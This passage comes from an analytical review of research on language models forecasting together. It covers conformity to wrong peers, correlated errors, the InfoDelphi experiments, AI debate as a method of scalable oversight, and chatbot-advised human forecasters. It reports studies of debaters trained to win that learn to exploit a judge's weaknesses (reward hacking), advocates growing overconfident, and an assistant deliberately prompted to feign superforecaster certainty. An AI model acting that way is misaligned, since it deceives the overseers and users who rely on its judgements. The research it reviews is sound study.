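The wording of the prompt can also change how a model uses a forecast it sees. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied bets on whether certain words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate, especially where the market was uncertain.

### Following a wrong majority

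A model that reads several peers may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often this happens in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone, then answered again after the researchers told it that other models had all given the same wrong answer.

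| What the model read | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| Four wrong peers, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers that the models replaced with the wrong answer they had read. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon. But even among correct answers that the models kept after reading one wrong peer answer, they gave up 14.7% on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science when four peers disagreed.

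Wrong peers were only slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason than when they gave only an answer, so most of their influence came from the answer itself. They were less persuasive when they expressed certainty. This may be a sensible reaction to bluster, but the theory that confidence improves debate depends on models giving confident peers extra weight, which untrained models seem not to do.

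Conformity can help a model when its peers are right. Collins objected to studies of "anchoring" that look only at cases where the advice was wrong, and the same objection applies to experiments in which every peer is wrong. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often a model with a wrong answer adopted a right one from its peers. They tested five prompts designed to make models less conformist, and every prompt that significantly helped models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to adopt correct answers from right ones. With the most effective of the earlier methods, which asks the model to reflect, models kept 7.9 more of every hundred correct answers on general knowledge questions but corrected 15.3 fewer of every hundred wrong ones.

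Asking a model to reason step by step before answering was the exception. It improved resistance by 7.2 points and openness to correction by 9.6 on general-knowledge subjects where models could work out the answer. On hard science and factual recall, the usual trade-off between the two remained. Forecasting seems closer to these subjects, since a model can check a base rate or a calculation but can't derive who will win an election. If so, a prompt that tells forecasting models to stand firm will probably make them reject some good corrections.

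Some of the conformity has nothing to do with evidence. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and varied only the peers' labels. The models followed unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time, peers labelled as members of their own group 16.7% of the time, and peers labelled as members of another group 7.6% of the time. Even meaningless groups had an effect, with models in "Group Blue" following "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Asking for reasoning first halved conformity to unlabelled peers and removed most of the effect of the labels. Delphi panels hide their members' names for a similar reason, and an organiser can just as easily remove the models' names from their rationales.

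Newer and larger models also conform to their peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every leading model tested did so to some degree. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. The models moved readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones. This matters for probability forecasts because they can change in small steps. A model at 70% might not move straight to 40% but might drift there over several rounds.

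### How to read their agreement

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks once they have read each other's reasoning. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of models exchange their reasoning on questions of fact and interpretation, then combined their confidence in several ways. One method added the models' log-odds as if their evidence were independent, so that two models at 75% yield 90%.

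The combined figures were overconfident because each model's confidence partly repeated the other's. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the total log-odds by a number between 0 and 1, chosen on a separate set of questions. With a multiplier of one half, two forecasts of 75% combine to 75%. The correction improved calibration without changing which answers the system gave or how it ranked them. Someone combining forecasts after an exchange could likewise choose the multiplier using past questions on which the same models had conferred.

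## Whether models need different evidence to learn from each other

Elahi and colleagues corrected for the overlap that arises when models read each other's reasoning. But models may overlap before then, because developers train them on much of the same text. If they already make the same mistakes, they can learn little from each other's reasoning. One proposed remedy is to give each model different documents, so that each has information the others lack.

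### How alike the models' errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability without any reasoning. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the usual formula gives 1.2.

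The correlation between the models' errors is a poor guide to how much the models have in common, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. When an event happens, both errors are negative or zero, and when it doesn't, both are positive or zero. This makes the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people who know nothing about them each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The covariance of their errors is the variance of the outcome, 0.25. The variance of each error is that plus the variance of the random number, 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. The correlation is therefore 0.25/0.333, or 0.75.

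| Two forecasters, when half of events happen | Correlation of their errors |
|---|---|
| Both always say 50% | 1.00 |
| Each says a random number | 0.75 |
| Each has a separate clue, right three times in four, and says 75% or 25% | 0.75 |
| Average pair of Spiro's models | 0.77 |

The forecasters with separate clues are the most informative comparison, because their evidence doesn't overlap and their Brier score would be 0.188, close to GPT-4o's 0.183. Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions and use the same definition of error. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would make it zero for both the random guessers and the forecasters with separate clues.

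Spiro's figure correctly implies that a plain average of the three models would be little more accurate than a single model. All three also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging can't correct a shared error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

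Random choice is a low benchmark, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the people who make a mistake, two people who err independently will choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time. But tempting errors still limit a group's accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time.

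### What a thousand copies are worth

Copies of one model overlap even more. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a factual question was true. Whether one copy was right had a correlation of 0.70 with whether another was right, compared with zero for independent guessers. The correlation was still about 0.6 when the copies answered separately, so they weren't just following the market price.

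To express this as a number of independent forecasters, Begin and colleagues use a formula in which *N* is the number of copies and *r* the correlation:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. As the number of copies grows, this figure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.43, which is why the researchers say that 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters. In their tests with up to 40 copies, the market was right on 66% to 70% of questions regardless of how many copies took part, and one copy alone was right on 70%.

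The exact figure may not apply to forecasting, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which copies of a model are especially likely to share. The correlation between copies can also change with training. In another model, Tulu 3, it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after developers trained the model to favour preferred answers.

The errors of different models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.40, which would make ten such models worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. But less correlated errors don't guarantee a more accurate group. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) combined Llama with Qwen, another small model, on exam questions. The correlation between members fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

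Some evidence from forecasts suggests that unusual errors are useful. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions and used the earlier questions to fit a weight for each model. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, with a correlation of 0.48, while a model's accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. But with only 15 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. The plain average was also worse than always answering 50%, and the weighted forecast was only slightly better than that.

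### Giving each copy its own documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to make copies of one model useful to each other by dividing the evidence between them. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and collected up to 30 short documents for each. Their system, InfoDelphi, has three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and works in four steps:

1. A standard formula ranks the documents by how well their words match the question. All three copies receive the top half. The system deals out the rest in turn, like cards, so with 30 documents each copy reads 15 shared and 5 private ones.
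2. Each copy gives a probability and a rationale.
3. Each copy reads its own documents again, together with the other copies' forecasts and rationales, and revises its forecast.
4. The system averages the revised forecasts in log-odds and gives more weight to those further from 50%.

The last step can change the result a lot. If the revised forecasts are 90%, 60% and 60%, their plain average is 70%, but InfoDelphi's combined forecast is 85%. A copy at 50% has no weight. Giving confident copies more weight makes sense if they are right more often, and they were. The quarter of forecasts closest to 50% were on the right side of it 63% of the time, compared with 95% for the most extreme quarter.

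Li and colleagues support the design with a formula for the correlation between two copies' errors. They assume that each copy's error is a weighted sum of a part due to the shared documents and a part due to its private ones. If *s* is the share of documents that everybody sees, and *V* and *W* are the variances of the shared and private parts, then

correlation = *s*²*V* / (*s*²*V* + (1 − *s*)²*W*)

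With an even split and equal variances, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If every document is shared, it is 1.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers depend on unrealistic assumptions. The formula gives a correlation of zero when the copies share no documents, yet the two forecasters with separate clues had a correlation of 0.75 under Spiro's definition of error, which Li and colleagues also use. The same assumptions imply that splitting the documents evenly halves the variance of each copy's error, even though each copy reads fewer documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents about the same question overlap and that language models may not combine evidence as the formula assumes.

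### What happened when they removed each part

Li and colleagues then changed one feature of the system at a time.

| Version of InfoDelphi | Brier score | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Private documents dealt at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weights at the end | 0.196 | 74.9% |
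| A third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| No exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Exchange without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |

The version without rationales provides the numbers-only comparison that many studies leave out. As in the full system, its copies got a second attempt and saw each other's forecasts, but they did no better than copies that never communicated. So the full system's benefit probably didn't come from the second attempt or from seeing the other copies' forecasts.

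Several of the other differences may be noise. When the researchers ran the full system three times, its score averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.178 in the table is therefore better than the system's usual result, and two runs of the same system would typically differ by about 0.01. Sharing all the documents made the score only 0.004 worse than the 0.189 average, so the experiment doesn't establish that private documents helped.

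The evidence that exchange helps is stronger. Over three runs, the average score improved from 0.208 without exchange to 0.189 with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by a similar amount, from 0.184 to 0.163, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout improved less, from 0.209 to 0.204. The gap between the full system and the version without rationales is still 0.022 if we use the 0.189 average, though the researchers report only one run of the version without rationales.

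Li and colleagues conclude that different evidence is the key to useful deliberation. But their table has no version with shared documents and no exchange, so it doesn't show how much exchange helps when everyone has the same documents. Other results in the paper allow a rough estimate. One copy that read all the documents scored 0.216, and an average of five such forecasts scored 0.221. If three copies with shared documents would have started at about that level, exchange improved their score by more than 0.02, about as much as it helped copies with private documents. The comparison is rough because the prompts and methods of combining forecasts differed, but it suggests that copies can learn from each other without different evidence.

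Schneider and Schramm's results don't show an advantage for private evidence either, since dividing the background information among models made little difference to how much they gained from conferring. But this was a weak test, because the information hardly improved forecasts in the first place.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini scored better with no documents (0.201) than with all of them (0.216), although slightly more of its forecasts were on the right side of 50% when it had the documents. The documents probably made it overconfident. InfoDelphi's average of 0.189 is therefore only 0.012 better than the score of a single copy that read nothing.

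### What the copies told each other

In the most impressive cases, one copy passed on a decisive fact. One question asked whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two copies had read about a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale, and forecast 97% and 93%. The third had read the sale's official page, which put the total at $276 million, and forecast 1%. After the exchange all three forecast 1%, and they were right. If they had shared only their forecasts, the third copy would have looked like an outlier.

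Some of these facts gave away the answer. In a similar question about the MegaETH sale, one copy had read a page showing that the market had already resolved to "No", although the researchers had meant to exclude documents from after the resolution. Another copy then lowered its forecast from 86% to 11%, which the paper presents as self-correction. The experiment shows that rationales can spread information, but passing on an outcome found in a document isn't forecasting. The paper doesn't estimate how many questions had this problem.

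In another case, the three copies corrected their forecasts without needing different evidence. The question was whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November 2025. All three had the correct release date, 18 November, but they interpreted the question as "by 28 November" and gave forecasts of 93% or more. After they exchanged rationales, all three forecasts fell to 3%. Li and colleagues credit the shared rationales. But all three copies had misread the question at first, so rereading it may have been enough to correct them.

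### Loss of variance as a sign of herding

To measure herding, Li and colleagues compared the variance of the three copies' forecasts before and after the exchange. Variance fell by 73% in the full system and by 90% to 92% when the copies shared all the documents or received private ones at random. If the forecasts started with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 73% fall in variance would reduce it to about 10 points and a 91% fall would reduce it to 6.

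Private evidence alone did not prevent convergence, though the researchers describe it as a safeguard against herding. Copies given randomly dealt private documents converged as much as copies that had all read the same documents. Something about how the full system chose the private documents preserved disagreement, but its Brier score was only 0.010 better than with random dealing, which is no larger than the typical difference between two runs.

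Herding and learning can both reduce variance, so a loss of variance doesn't show which occurred. On the Monad question, the copies' forecasts lost all their variance because two of the copies learned the truth. On whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three copies had read about strikes in June and forecast 98%, so there was almost no variance to lose. After reading each other, they forecast 99.5% or higher, but the market resolved to "No". The combined forecast of 99.6% had a log loss of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for a forecast of 98%.

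Checking whether groups converge on right or wrong answers is more informative. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on exam questions with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. After debate, the copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate was about as accurate as a vote among independent answers using a similar amount of computation. Its main harm was that the group's agreement became a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

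### Whether numbers alone can only lose information

Li and colleagues also argue from theory that copies which exchange only numbers can't learn anything. They cite a theorem from Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, which applies the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, someone who has only a processed version of some evidence can't recover the lost information by processing it further. In Li and colleagues' account, a copy's first forecast is based on its documents and its second is based on its first, so the second can't contain more information about the outcome than the first.

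The argument fails because the second forecast depends on more than the first. Each copy still has its own documents, and it also sees numbers that reflect documents it has never read. For example, if one of the forecasters with separate clues is at 75% and hears that the other is too, she should move to 90%. If she hears 25%, she should move to 50%. Hearing only the other's number improves her expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.15.

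Shin limits the theorem to closed systems, in which models see the evidence once and then work only from each other's output. InfoDelphi shows models the evidence again in each round, so the theorem does not apply to it. If it did, it would be as much an argument against sharing rationales as against sharing numbers, because the theorem is about models that exchange written arguments.

A different theorem supports exchanging numbers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, studied ideal reasoners who announce their forecasts in turn, as in Aumann's example. Each announcement can add to the information everyone shares but never reduce it. If the reasoners' private evidence is independent given the outcome, they will have pooled all of it by the time they agree. Frongillo and colleagues independently proved a similar result for both squared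 error and the measure of distance behind log loss. Their example of the two random bits remains an exception.

Language models are not ideal reasoners, so the version of the experiment without rationales is better evidence about them than either theorem. In that version, the copies gained nothing from seeing each other's numbers. This may be partly because the prompts limited each copy to the evidence provided and never mentioned that the others had read different documents. Another copy's forecast of 12% gives much less reason to update if it seems to be based on the same evidence. Explaining in the prompts how the documents had been divided would make the experiment a fairer test of sharing numbers alone.

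Debate can also leave models' rationales less well supported by evidence. In Shin's experiments on checking factual claims, one form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%. This may be one reason a third round didn't help InfoDelphi, though its score of 0.196 is within the normal variation between runs.

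### Private facts that nobody mentions

Private evidence can help a group only if its members pass it on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five read the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six more facts pointed to the right one, and each copy read only two of them.

After three rounds of debate, the group chose correctly on 18.2% of 200 puzzles. A single copy that read all the facts was right on 92.5%, and guessing would have scored 25%. Debate beat a vote without any exchange (7.7%) but did worse than a version in which the copies received messages from unrelated puzzles (24.8%).

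The copies mentioned all of their private facts on only 6% of the puzzles. They also reinforced each other's mistakes. When a copy and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the peers' messages were irrelevant. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, never chose correctly on 50 puzzles when the facts were divided among copies, but always did when it had all the facts. Private reasoning that the other copies couldn't read made up 94% of its text.

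The models were small, and the puzzle was designed so that the shared facts were misleading. InfoDelphi instead shared the documents that seemed most relevant, and its copies were more willing to cite what they had read. Even so, studies that divide evidence among models should also give all of it to one copy and compare the scores, because that copy did worse than the group on the Polymarket questions but far better on the puzzles.

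## What a judge gains from hearing both sides

In the exchanges described so far, the people or models who read the arguments also made the forecasts and could change their minds. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers assigned by the organiser, and a neutral judge decides which answer is right or how likely each one is.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues summarise the central idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026): it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A lone adviser who is wrong can leave out the fact that would reveal the mistake, while an opponent has good reason to mention it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which many of the mistakes people made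 after hearing one adviser arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

But an advocate wins by persuading the judge, and persuasive arguments are not always accurate. Irving and his co-authors themselves asked whether people would understand the debates.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues had strong language models debate questions about a text that weaker judges couldn't read. The debates made the judges more accurate, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked.

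### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, discussed the claim with the AI over three rounds, and answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" and cited sources. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

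In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with 507 people and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. The researchers also used language models as judges.

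| Judges | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing one adviser. In the COVID-19 study, the advantage of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views. A single adviser talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for a debate. Sceptics improved after either format, and the difference was not statistically significant.

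Whether a debate helps a judge more than a single adviser does depends on how often the adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it, and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. After debates they were right 70% of the time. An adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have helped these judges more than a debate did. Many AI advisers would be right that often on many subjects, so debate is most useful when the judge can't tell whether an adviser is reliable.

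Debate also improved the judges' calibration, but it still wasn't good. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. If judges had expressed 70% confidence in every answer after a debate, they would have scored 0.21. They did worse because they were overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

The gain among Carro and colleagues' human judges looks larger, but most of these judges began with the wrong answer. If the debate had only confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half the gain. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, so their final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. More confident judges were right more often, however. In this experiment and a related one, 75% of the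 judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all the judges.

Combining several judges' answers helped as well. Judges in small groups each read a debate, and the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

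### Models as judges

Language models gained less from debates than people did. With no special instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most of the other models Carro and colleagues tested showed no significant change. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, judges did significantly better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic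 was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good criticism may provide most of the benefit of a debate.

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative exchange on 620 difficult exam questions on which one of two models was right and the other wrong. Weak judges found the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, which is no better than a coin toss. They did better (57.0%) when they read each model's separate case without any exchange, and better still (62.1%) when the models had looked together for the source of their disagreement and could switch sides. But the cooperating models came to agree on at least 96% of the questions, and the judges almost always accepted their answer, so the judges had little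 effect on that result. Always choosing the answer of the model in each pair that was more accurate overall would have scored 64.6%.

### How confident the advocates become

A judge might also look at how confident each advocate is. In Prasad and Nguyen (2025), *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten language models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds of speeches, and after each round each model privately estimated its own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated estimates would average 50%.

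The models' estimates of their own chance of winning averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. By the end of the debates the average was 83.3%, and in 61.7% of debates both sides' estimates were 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. It still rose, from 50% to 57.1%, when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%.

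The advocates therefore became more overconfident as they read the opposing case, whereas the people in the 1980 experiment became better calibrated when they wrote reasons against their own answers. Having a side to defend may explain the difference, but the debate experiment can't confirm this because it tracked confidence from round to round only among the debaters. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. They estimated their chance of winning an argument, so the results don't show how well they would judge a fact or forecast an event. The results still give a judge good reason to ignore how confident an advocate claims to be.

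The quality of an advocate's argument may be more informative. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held. This helps the judge if those positions are usually right. But language models often make the same mistakes. If both debaters believe the wrong answer, the one assigned the right answer will probably argue less well.

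### Why forecasts are a harder test

No judge in these experiments had to forecast anything. The COVID-19 claims, science questions, exam questions and programming problems had known answers, and the policy motions had no right answer.

Two advocates arguing about a future event can both be honest and well informed, whereas if the question has a known answer, one of them is defending a falsehood, which a fact can often expose. If a candidate has a 30% chance of winning an election, each side can make true and relevant points. The judge has to find the right probability, and refuting one advocate would not help with that.

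Assigning one advocate to each side could also make unlikely events seem too likely. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a judge who hears two equally skilful speeches raises her forecast from 5% to 30%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.11. She could avoid this by starting from a base rate and asking how much each speech should change it, but none of the experiments tested this.

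### A supervisor that looks for the disagreement

A forecasting system can use disagreement without assigning sides. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that works in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model search the news separately, and each gives a forecast with its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, which is also a language model, reads all ten and identifies where they disagree, for example about a base rate or a factual claim.
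3. The supervisor searches for evidence that would settle the disagreement, gives a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise it keeps the average of the original ten.
4. A statistical correction moves the result away from 50%, because the models tend to be too cautious.

The researchers tested several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

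| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches for evidence | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts and their reasoning did worse than a plain average. Alur and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor did better than the average, which suggests that it helps to treat conflicting rationales as a list of things to check. But the supervisor could also gather more news, and the system ignored its less confident changes. Testing whether reading the disagreements mattered would have required giving another model the same number of extra searches without showing it the ten forecasts.

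The supervisor also improved the Brier score by only 0.0015, compared with 0.0042 from averaging ten forecasts and 0.0064 from moving the average away from 50%. The report gives two scores for a single forecast on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by more than the supervisor's improvement. It's unclear whether the supervisor still helps after the statistical correction, since the full system's score is 0.1076, the same as the corrected average's.

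These questions were about events after the model's training data ended, so they test forecasting more directly than the debates did. But the events had already happened when the researchers ran the test. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, and the supervisor's extra searches gave it another chance to find such information.

### Paying for explanations

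Whether advocates inform a judge or merely persuade her depends partly on how they are rewarded. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave prizes for the comments that team-mates voted most useful, which rewards a persuasive comment even if it is wrong. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) propose paying experts according to how much they improve someone else's forecast.

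In their scheme, experts arrive one at a time and read everything that earlier experts have written. Each gives a probability and a rationale to a supervisor, who then updates a public forecast. Once the outcome is known, the organiser pays each expert

payment = *a* × ln(supervisor's new probability / supervisor's previous probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened, and *a* sets the size of the payments. This is the expert's improvement to the supervisor's log loss, multiplied by *a*.

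Suppose the supervisor's forecast is 60%, *a* is $1,000, and an expert has evidence that justifies 80%. If she reports this honestly and the supervisor moves to 80%, she earns $288 if the event happens and loses $693 if it doesn't. She thinks the event is 80% likely, so she expects to gain about $92. If she exaggerates and persuades the supervisor to move to 95%, she earns $460 if the event happens and loses $2,079 if it doesn't, so she expects to lose about $48.

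Now suppose she is a debater arguing that the event will happen, and the organiser pays her $10 for every percentage point by which she raises the judge's forecast. Raising it from 60% to 80% earns her $200, and raising it from 60% to 95% earns her $350. She is paid the same whether or not the event happens, so only her opponent gives her any reason not to exaggerate.

Developers can create the same incentive by training models to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on another model's verdicts, concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. Limiting speech length prevented this in its experiments, but short speeches leave less room to explain a subtle error.

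An expert who is paid only for improving the forecast has no reason to write a rationale if the supervisor trusts them, because the supervisor will move to 80% on hearing the number alone. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any forecast that comes without a rationale. The organiser must also set the payments high enough to cover the work. If the expert values the effort of writing the rationale at $20, *a* must be at least about $219 in the example.

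Rationales help the supervisor by showing which evidence is new. In the researchers' model, if any two experts share half their evidence, five experts who exchange only numbers move the log-odds as far, on average, as 1.67 experts with separate evidence. With rationales, the figure is at least 1.94. If the experts share all of their evidence or none of it, rationales make no difference in this model, because the numbers are enough.

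An expert could still support an honest forecast with a false explanation, because the basic scheme pays the same for any rationale that moves the supervisor to 80%, even if its evidence is invented. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, since a false rationale would mislead the experts who come afterwards. Their results are mathematical, and they have not tested the scheme on people or models.

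The payments also have to wait for the outcome, so the scheme is unsuitable for questions about 2100. For these, the researchers propose paying experts for moving the forecast closer to its final value, with the exchange ending at a time nobody can predict. They argue that a misleading rationale would be unlikely to last until then, because later experts could correct it. That seems reasonable if the later experts know better, but this version would also pay them for agreeing on a mistake they all share.

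## What happens when people are advised by a model

A person who consults a chatbot about a forecast hears from one adviser with no opponent, the arrangement that misled many judges in the debate experiments. But she can ask the chatbot anything, and she makes the final forecast herself. In the best-known experiment of this kind, advice from a model made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the model to reason badly.

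### A good adviser and a bad one

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. Everyone had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot, and could then consult it as much or as little as they liked. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three:

- The "superforecasting" assistant had instructions to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and state its uncertainty.
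- The overconfident assistant had instructions to ignore base rates, argue for an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and present itself as a superforecaster.
- The control assistant had instructions to be helpful but to give no forecasts.

The first two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. The control ran on DaVinci-003, a much weaker model.

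The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth, trimmed the most extreme errors, and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants for their own forecasts. The table compares each assistant's errors with the average errors of the people who used it.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
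|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
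| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

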